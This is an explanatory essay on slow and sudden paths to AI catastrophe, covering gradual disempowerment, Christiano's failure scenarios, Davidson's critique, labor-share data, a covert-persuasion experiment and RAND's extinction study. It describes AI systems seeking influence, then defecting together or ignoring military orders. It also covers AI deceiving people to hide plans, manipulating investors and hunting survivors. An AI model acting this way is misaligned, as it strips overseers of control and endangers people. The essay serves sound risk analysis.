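The best real-world evidence for this comes from "rentier states", whose governments get most of their revenue from oil or similar sources and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and retired people have great influence in many democracies though they do little paid work, so institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. However, Norway still taxes its citizens heavily, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves,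 so neither case shows what would happen if almost everyone's labor lost its value.

### How losses in one area speed losses in others

The economy, culture and government might fail to protect each other. If AI took people's jobs, for example, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that this would only move the problem. People would rely more on the government at a time when it needed them less, because it would depend less on taxes from their work.

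Companies that profit from replacing people with AI could use their money to shape laws and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Friendlier laws would then make these companies richer. Managers, officials and consumers could bring this about just by each doing what helps them in the short run, without any AI planning it or disobeying anyone.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar process and emphasizes how hard it would be to reverse. Once AI-run operations set the pace, competitors need more AI to keep up, and people lose the skills they would need to take back control. At some point the process would become irreversible, perhaps without anyone noticing.

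Kulveit and colleagues give no dates of their own, but they quote an estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. He gives a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, most likely in the 2030s, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. This is one person's judgment, but it suggests that a "gradual" catastrophe could take ten or twenty years.

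### Christiano's earlier account

Paul Christiano anticipated much of this in *What failure looks like* (2019), which describes two ways things could go wrong. The first arises because machine learning works best on goals that are easy to measure. It is easier to train an AI to persuade someone than to help that person find the truth, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. As AI improves, the gap between the measure and the real aim grows. Police forces might lower their figures by suppressing complaints, and advisers might convince investors that their money was changing the world when it wasn't.

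People would correct such problems for a while, but the corrections would eventually become too complicated to manage without more AI, which would again pursue something measurable. Experts would disagree about whether anything was wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

In the second part, training produces some systems that seek influence for themselves. They behave well at first because being useful is a good way to gain influence. During a war, natural disaster or cyberattack, many of them stop cooperating at the same time, and society depends on them too heavily to recover. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang". He also describes a bloodless version in which military leaders give an order one day and the automated forces ignore it.

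| Account | What goes wrong | Does AI seek power? | What people might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulative risk (Kasirzadeh) | Many harms weaken society until a shock destroys it | Not necessarily | Worsening crises |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Institutions stop needing people | Not necessarily | Growth and convenience, with less say |
| "Whimper" (Christiano) | AI pursues measurable stand-ins for what people want | No | Good statistics and a vague sense that something is wrong |
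| "Bang" (Christiano) | Influence-seeking systems fail or defect together | Yes | Little, then obvious destruction |

Christiano and Kulveit et al. differ most on alignment, the degree to which an AI system does what people want. Christiano assumes that developers fail to make AI systems try to do what their operators intend. Kulveit et al. argue that people could lose their influence even if every system did its assigned job, because an AI that faithfully serves a company or ministry may still help that institution stop needing people.

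Christiano has since described a much faster takeover, which is consistent with the 2019 essay's caveat that failure would look more like the sudden version if AI improved quickly enough. A gradual decline requires AI to spread through society before any one system can seize control, and there may not be time for that if the shortest forecasts for superhuman AI are right.

### Would aligned assistants warn people?

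The most detailed criticism is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a set of rough notes by the AI researcher Tom Davidson. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power over everyone else. If alignment succeeds, he argues, the leaders of the main countries and AI companies could ask truthful, superintelligent assistants what was likely to happen. They would learn that they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to agree on how to prevent it.

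Davidson compares their position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating once but both do better over time if they cooperate. Suppose two countries each get 3 points a year if both keep people in charge and 1 point if neither does. A country that automates alone gets 5 points while its rival gets nothing. If cheating ends cooperation for good, the cheat gets 5 points once and then 1 point a year. When each country values next year's points at a fraction *d* of this year's, cooperation is better if:

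3 ÷ (1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d* ÷ (1 − *d*)

This holds when *d* is at least one half, so even fairly impatient countries could cooperate. But each country must be able to see whether the other has cheated, and a year's head start must not be enough to win outright. If it were, there would be no later rounds in which to punish the cheater.

Davidson also tries to build the strongest case for the other side, and finds it more convincing than expected. In this scenario, about 20 companies develop leading AI systems, and hundreds more adapt them for customers. Users prefer assistants that flatter them, so companies whose assistants give blunt warnings lose business. People who profit from handing over control adopt beliefs that justify it, such as the view that AI deserves to inherit the world. Governments can't agree to stop because neither side will let the other's AI inspect its own AI closely enough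 to show it can be trusted.

People in such a world have aligned AI in principle but seldom ask it uncomfortable questions. Davidson still doubts that everyone would be fooled. AI has to be accurate on questions that people can check, and that accuracy may carry over to other questions. AI companies could also keep truthful models for their own use. Davidson guesses that complete human disempowerment with alignment solved is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

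A related objection applies to scenarios in which AI is slightly misaligned but doesn't seek power. Developers would presumably assign millions of AIs to research fixes for the remaining problems. If those AIs were aligned well enough, each improvement would help with the next. If they were sabotaging the work, the danger would be a takeover instead. Gradual disempowerment would require AI to stay between these two states for years. That could happen if alignment became harder as AI systems took on more complicated work, but nobody knows whether it would.

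### Would owners and voters keep control?

People could lose their wages without losing all their income. Davidson points out that people own the companies, land and computers that an automated economy would use. If AI systems earn nothing, all the income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, competition between easily copied systems might drive those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left.

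This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose economic power, but it is much less reassuring for people who own little. It also assumes that owners can make use of what they own. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. In Christiano's account, investors own ever more on paper while their AI advisers manipulate them. In Davidson's own worst case, people have to use superintelligent AI to compete, and the AI diverts more than 99% of the value to its own ends.

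To keep people from depending on annual government payments, Davidson suggests that the state give everyone some capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the interest. People would then have their own income, and a government would have to take their property away to make them dependent again. But ownership relies on courts and police to enforce it, so this would help only if the state continued to respect its citizens' rights.

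Voters might also act once the problem became visible. Davidson sees this as a reason to put off some of the work, because people will understand a gradual change better as it unfolds and will have more capable AI to help them respond. A sudden takeover would not give them that opportunity. But in a gradual change, people might lose bargaining power as their understanding improved, leaving them less able to act on what they had learned.

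Delegating work to AI isn't harmful in itself. Davidson thinks well-aligned AI could make better decisions than people, and that refusing to hand control to it might be a serious mistake. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, a city that lets AI run its buses isn't permanently disempowered if its residents can still change or replace the system.

### Past automation and public resistance

Workers replaced by machines have usually found other jobs, despite past predictions of permanent mass unemployment. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may be different because earlier machines took over only narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to calculate. AI could make that decision too, and could also do whatever new jobs automation creates.

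The reply depends on AI becoming better or cheaper at nearly everything. If customers still wanted human teachers, or robots remained expensive, people would keep some economic leverage. But rising wages would not show that this leverage will last. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages grow while AI makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. For much of that time, wages would rise much as they did in earlier waves of automation.

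A different criticism is that people would resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe a society that slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. Jedlička says they include feedback that worsens the risks but omit feedback that would slow them, such as strikes, political movements and changes in public opinion. People also react to what they expect. A rumor that a bank is failing can cause a run that ruins a healthy bank, and fear of AI could likewise change politics long before AI made most workers unnecessary.

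Societies might split over AI, ban some uses of it, or go through a period of serious conflict. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity", in contrast to the technological singularity, a hypothetical threshold beyond which AI transforms the world. The possibility of such an upheaval makes a smooth decline less likely, but conflict over AI could be dangerous too.

The criticism is somewhat overstated. Kasirzadeh's surveillance example includes citizens who resist, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, taxes on AI revenue and stronger democratic institutions, though they consider limits on AI mostly stopgaps. Christiano expected popular demands for reform and thought some countries might slow down sharply, but predicted they would fall behind economically and militarily. The disagreement is mostly about whether resistance would succeed, which probably depends on how many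 countries took part. Jedlička's historical examples show that societies can change a technology's course, but they don't show how often societies succeed when there is this much competition.

### What can be measured now

No published measurement shows that gradual disempowerment is under way or that it would be permanent. Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators, including the labor share of income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the share of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of legislation. The labor share has by far the longest record.

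The labor share is the percentage of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. In the third quarter of 2026, it was 52.7% for US businesses outside farming, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) puts employees' pay and benefits at 49.6% of the whole economy's income, and 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

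The decline in the US labor share began long before modern AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the business measure peaked at 66.2% in 1960 and has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010. Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dates the start of the fall to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Kulveit and colleagues had described the US labor share as remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century, but that description no longer fits these series well.

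The figures also don't suggest that employers are replacing workers on a large scale. Total hours worked didn't change in the third quarter and have grown by 0.4% a year since late 2019. The labor share has fallen because the value of what workers produce has risen faster than their pay. Over the past year, output per hour rose 2.4%, while hourly pay rose 0.7% after inflation. AI may have contributed to that gap, but we can't use the labor share to separate its effect from other causes, such as weaker bargaining power.

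The rest of the income also still goes to people. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that corporate profits have reached a record share, but those profits belong to shareholders. So far, the data fit Davidson's worry about concentrated wealth better than a transfer of power from people to machines. For the same reason, Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure AI's share of the economy separately from both labor and capital.

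*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies chatbots' influence over individuals by examining real conversations for "situational disempowerment", which it distinguishes from deference. Deferring to advice is often sensible, and a patient who follows a good doctor's instructions is still pursuing their own aims. Counting how often users take an AI's advice would therefore be a poor way to measure lost control.

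The study also suggests an intermediate step toward gradual disempowerment. Before people compete with independent AI systems, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while humans remain nominally in charge. Records of individual conversations can't test this hypothesis, because it concerns how the effects might add up across an economy.

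The best experiment so far on slow, hidden persuasion found only a small effect. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from three US states. After participants had used the chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever it could do so naturally in conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

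Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point after the hidden persuasion, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and by about 21 points after the open conversation.

The hidden messages often had no chance to work. After five weeks, only a third of that group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to the site, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. Limited exposure doesn't explain the whole result, though. Even if the entire effect came from the 60% who did see a mention, their average shift would be about 0.057 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

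The experiment is good evidence that a company could not easily change political views by slipping a few remarks into everyday conversations. But it covered only one policy, over eight weeks, with an average of two or three relevant conversations per person, so it is weaker evidence about influence that builds up over years and across many subjects, or about a society in which most people get their news and advice from AI.

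Gradual disempowerment might also resemble the open conversation more than the hidden remarks. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, politicians, managers and consumers ask AI what to do, so the AI would not need to wait for a chance to influence them. The change of 21 points after one open conversation shows that people can be very open to influence when they discuss the subject directly, but not that they would lose the ability to change their minds again.

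## Can a slow decline end in sudden collapse, and when is it too late?

A catastrophe can be slow at one stage and fast at another. Years of decline might leave a society unable to survive an ordinary crisis, or a week-long seizure of power might cause harm that builds over generations. People could lose their last chance to change the outcome at either stage, even while nothing seems to be wrong.

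### Is there a decisive moment?

Toby Ord uses "catastrophe" in its everyday sense of "a single decisive event", not for a combination of events that are bad when added up. For him, an existential catastrophe is the moment in history when humanity failed. Kasirzadeh objects that this overlooks harms that build up. Individual greenhouse gas emissions, for example, make almost no difference to the climate, but together they change it greatly and perhaps irreversibly.

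Kasirzadeh and Ord disagree less than they seem to. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, the slow decline also ends with a triggering event, and Ord could treat the point of no return in a slow process as its decisive moment. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), Li, Jiang and Liu describe looking at events and looking at long-term patterns as two ways of examining risk. They say the two can overlap because accumulated effects may contribute to a later catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also notes that even a collapse with a clear trigger depends on weaknesses that build up beforehand.

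A definition can also place a catastrophe within a period instead of at a single moment. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers one under which a catastrophe occurs between two dates if humanity's prospects worsen enough between them. "Prospects" here means the probability-weighted average value of possible futures, and "enough" means a large fraction of the loss that immediate extinction would cause. If prospects worsened by 5% a year and a large fraction meant half, no single year would count as a catastrophe, but any 14-year period would.

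Kasirzadeh's distinction is more useful for separating causes, because a catastrophe caused by one superintelligent system calls for different safeguards than one caused by many ordinary systems. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI for the first kind, called decisive, and a network of bodies that monitor different sectors for the second, called accumulative.

This matters for a dispute about how humanity might survive AI. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways. Scientific obstacles might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If powerful AI did arrive, its aims might not lead it to destroy people, or people might reliably detect and disable any system whose aims did. The paper treats these as four layers of protection, any one of which is enough. If each layer had a 50% chance of failing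 once the earlier ones had failed, the chance of all four failing would be about 6%.

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh objects that one layer may not be enough. If AI stopped improving, no single system could overpower humanity, but the weaker systems already used in banks, governments and armies could still make society fragile. Cappelen and colleagues could reply that they define "extremely powerful" as capable of threatening humanity's survival, so a real plateau would rule out this danger. But the first layer would then have to prevent dangerous combinations of ordinary systems as well as dangerous individual systems, which makes it less likely to hold.

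### Three possible sequences

Slow erosion can leave a system vulnerable to a shock. Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from others, so the system could still absorb shocks until reserves fell past a tipping point. Nobody noticed or corrected this loss of resilience. The crisis came when a triggering event exposed weaknesses that the banks shared, and no single powerful bank caused it.

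A sudden seizure of power can also come first, with most of the harm later. In Greaves's imagined case "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for most people. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. However, advanced AI has made the regime permanent, and only its inner circle knows. Greaves would date the catastrophe to the takeover, even if people learned only later that the regime was permanent. The rulers here are human, but an AI takeover could follow the same order. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people lose control more than two years before the killing starts.

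Erosion might also never lead to a shock. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Paul Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. People would then have no other way to get the work done. The AI workers would be doing almost everything in the world, wouldn't want to go back, and could stop anyone who tried to undo the arrangement. This assumes that the AI workers would resist. If they accepted instructions to hand the work back, people would still have to do it themselves, but they could take it over in stages.

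Jedlička thinks gradual disempowerment could proceed for years until a revolution or unrest interrupts it with little warning. Such an upheaval could restore human control, but if the authorities suppressed it, they might strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades.

### Thresholds and feedback

A threshold is a level beyond which a small further change has a large effect. A glass under increasing pressure may show no visible change until it shatters. Feedback occurs when an effect acts on its own cause. In an example from Sienicki and Sienicki, a communications failure hinders emergency crews, which delays repairs and prolongs the failure. Feedback can also limit damage, as when an outage prompts operators to switch on backup equipment.

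A simple calculation shows how feedback can create a threshold. Suppose that each failure in a network causes *k* further failures on average. If *k* is below 1, one initial failure leads to this many in total:

1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

The total is 2 when *k* is 0.5, and 10 when *k* is 0.9. Once *k* rises above 1, a chain of failures can keep growing until it runs out of systems to disrupt. In a given society, *k* might rise from 0.5 to 0.9 over ten years and bring only larger versions of familiar disruptions. A further rise of just over 0.1 would then make a general collapse possible.

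*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) finds a different threshold in a toy model of AI agents that multiply by succeeding at cyber tasks. If the agents work alone, their population grows only when each agent is capable enough. If they collaborate, growth takes off once the population passes a certain size. Agents that are only a nuisance in small numbers could therefore be a serious threat in large numbers, even if no individual agent improves.

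These models explain how a slow change could have an abrupt result, but nobody has measured *k* for a whole society. Sienicki and Sienicki note that even well-established models of cascading failures apply to real infrastructure only if researchers know what depends on what, and which protections would still work. A steep but smooth decline could also look like a threshold to people living through it, while leaving them more time to respond than a real threshold would.

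### The point of no return

People could pass the point of no return, when they have no way left to put things right, before any harm is visible. To reverse course, they need skilled staff, institutions that are still free to act, and alternatives to the AI systems. They could lose all of these while the services they use every day kept improving.

Daniel Kokotajlo made a version of this argument in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). The essay defines the point of no return as the time when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and argues that this could come years before economic growth speeds up. At first, an AI seeking power would only have to neutralize its opponents, perhaps by supporting officials who already believed that a faulty safety method worked. It would not need to command armies at that stage, and further delay would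 then help it.

Economic transformation could take longer because companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors. An early system that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a political faction might find it worth the price. Kokotajlo also accepts that economic growth could speed up before the point of no return, which he expects to be an extended period in which people gradually lose influence.

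The essay uses European colonialism as its historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world output didn't start growing much faster until around 1850. Kokotajlo thinks that by 1700 people outside Europe could do little to change which societies would dominate the world.

This is good evidence that world output can be a poor measure of who is gaining power. It is weaker evidence that a point of no return comes before visible harm, because the conquered peoples could clearly see the harm. It is also a doubtful example of permanence, because most of the colonies eventually became independent, although the populations and cultures that conquest had destroyed could not be restored. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies.

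The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that people's capacity to run essential systems without AI falls by 8% a year, as experienced staff retire and operators scrap manual equipment. Suppose also that a society could survive shutting down its AI only while it had more than half of its original capacity. After *t* years, the remaining share is 0.92 to the power of *t*. The option of a shutdown expires when this share reaches one half:

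*t* = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(0.92) ≈ 8.3 years

If capacity falls by 4% a year, the option lasts about 17 years. How long it lasts also depends on how much capacity a society needs to survive, which nobody would know exactly.

| Capacity needed to survive a shutdown | Option expires if capacity falls 8% a year | Option expires if capacity falls 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the original | 6.1 years | 12.5 years |
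| 50% | 8.3 years | 17.0 years |
| 40% | 11.0 years | 22.4 years |

Nothing visible happens when the option expires, because the AI systems keep running. A crisis that forces a shutdown might come in year 20 or never. People would also have to act well before the deadline. If training took three years to stop the decline in capacity, they would have to start by about year 5, when they still had roughly two-thirds of their original capacity and little reason for alarm.

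But a society that can't survive an immediate shutdown can still recover. If it noticed the problem in year 9, it could keep its AI running while it trained people and rebuilt manual controls, until it could survive a shutdown again. The decline becomes irreversible only when something also prevents the rebuilding, such as hostile AI systems or competition so severe that no country can spare the resources to maintain skills it rarely uses.

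### Which warning signs could people track?

The example is a reason to measure how much essential work people can still do without AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* similarly emphasizes what humans cannot do more than what AI can do. Central banks make a comparable measurement with stress tests, which became an important tool after the 2008 financial crisis. The tests estimate whether a bank could meet its obligations after a sudden shock, so they can reveal weakness before the bank fails. Vredenburgh thinks researchers should develop similar tests for society's vulnerability to AI.

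A hospital could, for example, try to work without AI for a day. But its staff might prepare for a scheduled test, and a hospital that passed on its own could still fail if the power grid and telephone network were struggling at the same time. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that seemingly separate safeguards may depend on the same communications or institutions. If they do, it is more informative to find out what they all rely on than to count them.

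Other signs are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Economic growth could come after the point of no return, and could be strong while people were losing influence. A low number of accidents might mean AI systems were safe, or that the society still had enough spare capacity to hide its growing weakness. A rising number might only reflect wider use or better reporting. Kasirzadeh expects partial recoveries along the way, which could make even a general decline hard to see.

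Researchers could also follow AI users over time, though it would be difficult to establish what caused any changes. If a person becomes more isolated while using an AI assistant, Li and colleagues note, the assistant might be contributing to the isolation, or the person might be using it because they were already isolated. Averages can also mislead. In one study they cite, social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some adolescents and worse for others, with little or no link for the rest. AI's influence isn't always harmful, since people who used AI companions reported feeling briefly less lonely.

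Ecology offers another approach, because ecologists also study populations and ecosystems with many interacting parts. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecological models. Their value as warnings depends on whether AI systems spread and interact enough like the populations in those models, which researchers would have to test against real data.

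The best evidence about sudden takeover might come too late. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that even indirect experiments on the danger typically require building powerful AI, which increases the danger if it is real. The paper therefore recommends more theoretical work, but a theory that nobody can safely test may not persuade a government to stop a profitable technology.

### Would a smaller disaster prompt a correction?

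Some people expect an accident to bring about a ban on dangerous AI research when arguments can't. Cappelen and colleagues think this is more likely if the accident is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if developers couldn't have prevented it with a minor change. A near miss might also be enough. But the most persuasive accidents are less likely to happen, and the very largest might leave nobody alive to learn from them.

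Societies have turned away from some dangerous technologies but not others. Cappelen and colleagues credit the *Hindenburg* disaster with ending the development of airships, and note that the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island greatly affected American nuclear construction although it injured nobody. Air pollution kills about 7 million people a year and cars kill more than a million, but societies have banned neither cars nor most polluting devices.

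These differences may depend on whether people had a substitute, since the number of deaths clearly doesn't explain them. Airplanes could replace airships, and coal could replace nuclear power. American utilities were also already canceling reactor orders before 1979. Cars had no substitute that most drivers would accept. If substitutes are the main reason, an early AI accident would be much more likely to lead to a ban than a later one, because people would not yet depend on AI for so much.

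Accidents may be even less helpful when the danger accumulates. In Vredenburgh's banking example, loans between banks kept cash shortages from causing failures that might have led to stricter regulation, while the reserves continued to shrink. Regulators expanded stress testing after the 2008 crisis, when the system had already failed. They could do so because the world recovered, which it would not do after an existential catastrophe.

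Correcting small problems could also remove the warnings that people need. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects people to solve small versions of the problem with influence-seeking AI systems, and so see no medium-sized failures before many systems fail at once. A long record of successful fixes would then encourage people to rely on AI more, even though none of the fixes had been tested against a simultaneous failure.

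Resilience is meant to absorb shocks, but after each one, people would need to check how much spare capacity the response had used and whether anyone had replaced it. Investigators who looked only for ways to prevent the same accident would miss this.

Taking precautions before an accident has happened is difficult for a related reason. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, people should avoid choices that carry a sufficient chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh points out that which choices the principle rules out depends on how many are considered together. If each of 100 decisions to deploy AI independently added a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the combined chance would be about 9.5%. A regulator might forbid the whole set, yet approve all 100 decisions if it assessed them separately, because each would bring a clear benefit for a very small risk.

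## Could AI kill everyone, and how long would that take?

Humanity goes extinct only when the last group of people dies, so a prediction of extinction has to account for every scattered population. A society can collapse when just a few vital systems fail. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from the loss of the ability to reproduce. If everyone became permanently infertile tomorrow, humanity would have passed a point of no return, but the youngest people might live for another century.

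Public estimates of "doom" are little help here because they often combine several outcomes. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance at 10–20%, calls such numbers wild guesses.

### RAND's study

The most detailed skeptical study is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy. Vermeer summarized it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They tried to disprove this by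 examining how an AI might use nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change. They considered only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they didn't count a collapse that left survivors as extinction.

The hypothesis held for nuclear weapons. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them, but the team expected some people to survive even if an AI launched them all. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

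The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 5,000 people out of 8.2 billion, a disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of them. The team thought engineered pathogens might come close to killing everyone they infected, but many communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to reach them too to cause extinction. The team could not tell whether a pathogen was likely to cause extinction, but did not rule it out.

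Deliberate heating of the climate came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Faster warming from carbon dioxide would not kill everyone, since people could move toward the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, and enough of them could leave nowhere habitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that this is "a true extinction threat". The team was unsure what AI would add, because people could in principle do this without it.

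According to the study, an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't discover the plan in time

The team concluded that an AI without all four would fail. Vermeer thinks someone could build an AI that has them all, perhaps unintentionally, but argues that this possibility doesn't justify giving up the benefits of AI. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases and improve pandemic surveillance, which would lower the risk of extinction whether or not AI was the cause.

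The first requirement is the most doubtful. Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but this may reflect which scenarios the team chose. All three involve turning a known hazard into a weapon, and none involves people dying as a by-product of something else the AI does. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch, 2025) first sorts scenarios by whether the deaths were intended, which leaves room for unintended extinction.

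### Reaching the last survivors

The study's findings suggest that killing everyone would take much longer than killing most people. The timings in this table are rough inferences, not RAND's estimates.

| Route | First phase | What extinction would still require | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Hours or days of explosions, then years of famine | Something else to kill the scattered survivors | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
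| Pathogens | Weeks to a few years of spreading disease | Finding and killing isolated communities | Unknown, but not ruled out |
| Deliberate heating | Hidden manufacturing, then decades of warming | Little, if enough gas stays in the air | A true threat, but AI's role is unclear |

With nuclear weapons or pathogens, a fast first phase would leave a long search for survivors. Suppose, for illustration, that 800,000 people remain in 8,000 groups of 100, and that an AI finds half of the remaining groups each year. After *t* years, the number of groups left is:

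8,000 × 0.5^*t*

Fewer than 5,000 people would remain after about 7 years, and only one group would remain after about 13. If the AI found only 10% of the remaining groups each year, these times would be about 48 and 85 years. A real search could speed up as the AI built more machines, or slow down because the last groups would be the hardest to find. In *AI 2027*, pathogens kill most people within hours, and drones then hunt down the survivors over an unspecified period.

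Deliberately heating the planet would be slower at first because the oceans take decades to warm, so people would have time to notice and respond. But the greenhouse gases would spread everywhere, so no one would have to search for survivors.

Survivors could also die out without being hunted down. According to The Sociable's account of the RAND report, a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so the risk of extinction could be high even if enough people survived to rebuild. An attacker might also combine several methods.

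*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) provides a way to describe such a lingering danger. Let *M*(*t*) be the chance that humanity is still alive *t* years after an AI takeover. If eventual extinction is certain, humanity's expected lifespan after the takeover is:

*ET* = ∫ *M*(*t*) d*t*, from *t* = 0 to infinity

If the danger of extinction stays constant at a rate of *h* per year, humanity will survive for 1 ÷ *h* years on average. A constant danger of 1% a year makes extinction certain eventually, but humanity would last another 100 years on average. If the danger instead started at 10% a year and fell continuously, halving every year, humanity would have about an 87% chance of never dying out from it. Long-run survival therefore depends more on whether the danger fades than on how large it is at first.

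An AI that still relied on people for electricity and spare parts would undermine itself by killing them too early. The RAND team considered a pandemic spread by AI and concluded that, once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The AI would then stop working just as it began searching for isolated survivors. To kill everyone, it would have to wait until machines could run the power plants and factories.

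This dependence gives people some protection, but only against an AI that plans well and aims to keep running. A reckless or mistaken system could still kill billions before it failed. Any long-lived greenhouse gases it released would keep heating the planet after it stopped.

### Would an AI in control need to hurry?

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, replied to RAND a month later in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that those who seize power seldom do so by killing everyone in the territory they want. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's 9 million people. An AI could similarly gain control by demonstrating its strength, manipulating what people believe, or hiring them to do what it needed. It could then cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan".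 A commenter on the article added that there would be "no hurry", since the AI could have billions of years.

On this reply, three of RAND's four requirements are much easier to meet. An AI in control of the world would already have access to its physical systems. It would have less need to hide, because nobody could stop it. It could have people build the machines that would replace them, so that killing them wouldn't shut it down. It would also have time for an 85-year search for survivors, which would be a serious obstacle for an attacker at war with several armies.

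The reply doesn't remove the first requirement, since an AI in control would still need a reason to kill people, or at least to do something that killed them. It also doesn't show that RAND was wrong about any of the three methods. A critic in the comments complained that the reply changed the question, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of causing extinction. That is a fair defense of the study, but Vermeer also drew a conclusion about whether to halt AI development, and the chance of a takeover matters a great deal to that conclusion. The study shows how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone while people can still fight back, though it is much less reassuring about what would happen if they no longer could.

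The Rotterdam example is weaker than it looks. The figure of 0.01% leaves out deaths from several days of fighting before the surrender. The Dutch also surrendered to an occupier that needed workers and officials, so most could expect to live. Their government continued the war from London, and Allied armies ended the occupation within five years. The example shows that an invader can gain control without killing many people, but not that control will last long enough for a slow extermination.

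The Observatory also objects that an advanced AI would not be limited to three methods that people already know about. This is true, but hard to weigh, because nobody can estimate how well an unknown method would work.

### The tournament argument

In 2022, three years before RAND, forecasters made a similar point about scattered populations in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about various catastrophes and tried to persuade one another. The tournament counted a population below 5,000 as extinction. Rose Hadshar describes the participants' reasons in a summary written with the institute.

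One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand people belong to tribes with no outside contact. Another argued that an AI would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than to exterminate the world's raccoons, as neither could threaten it. Finding all these people would take a lot of resources, so the AI would have to want extinction as an end in itself. Armed forces would also try to destroy the mines, factories and chip supplies the AI needed before it could finish taking them over.

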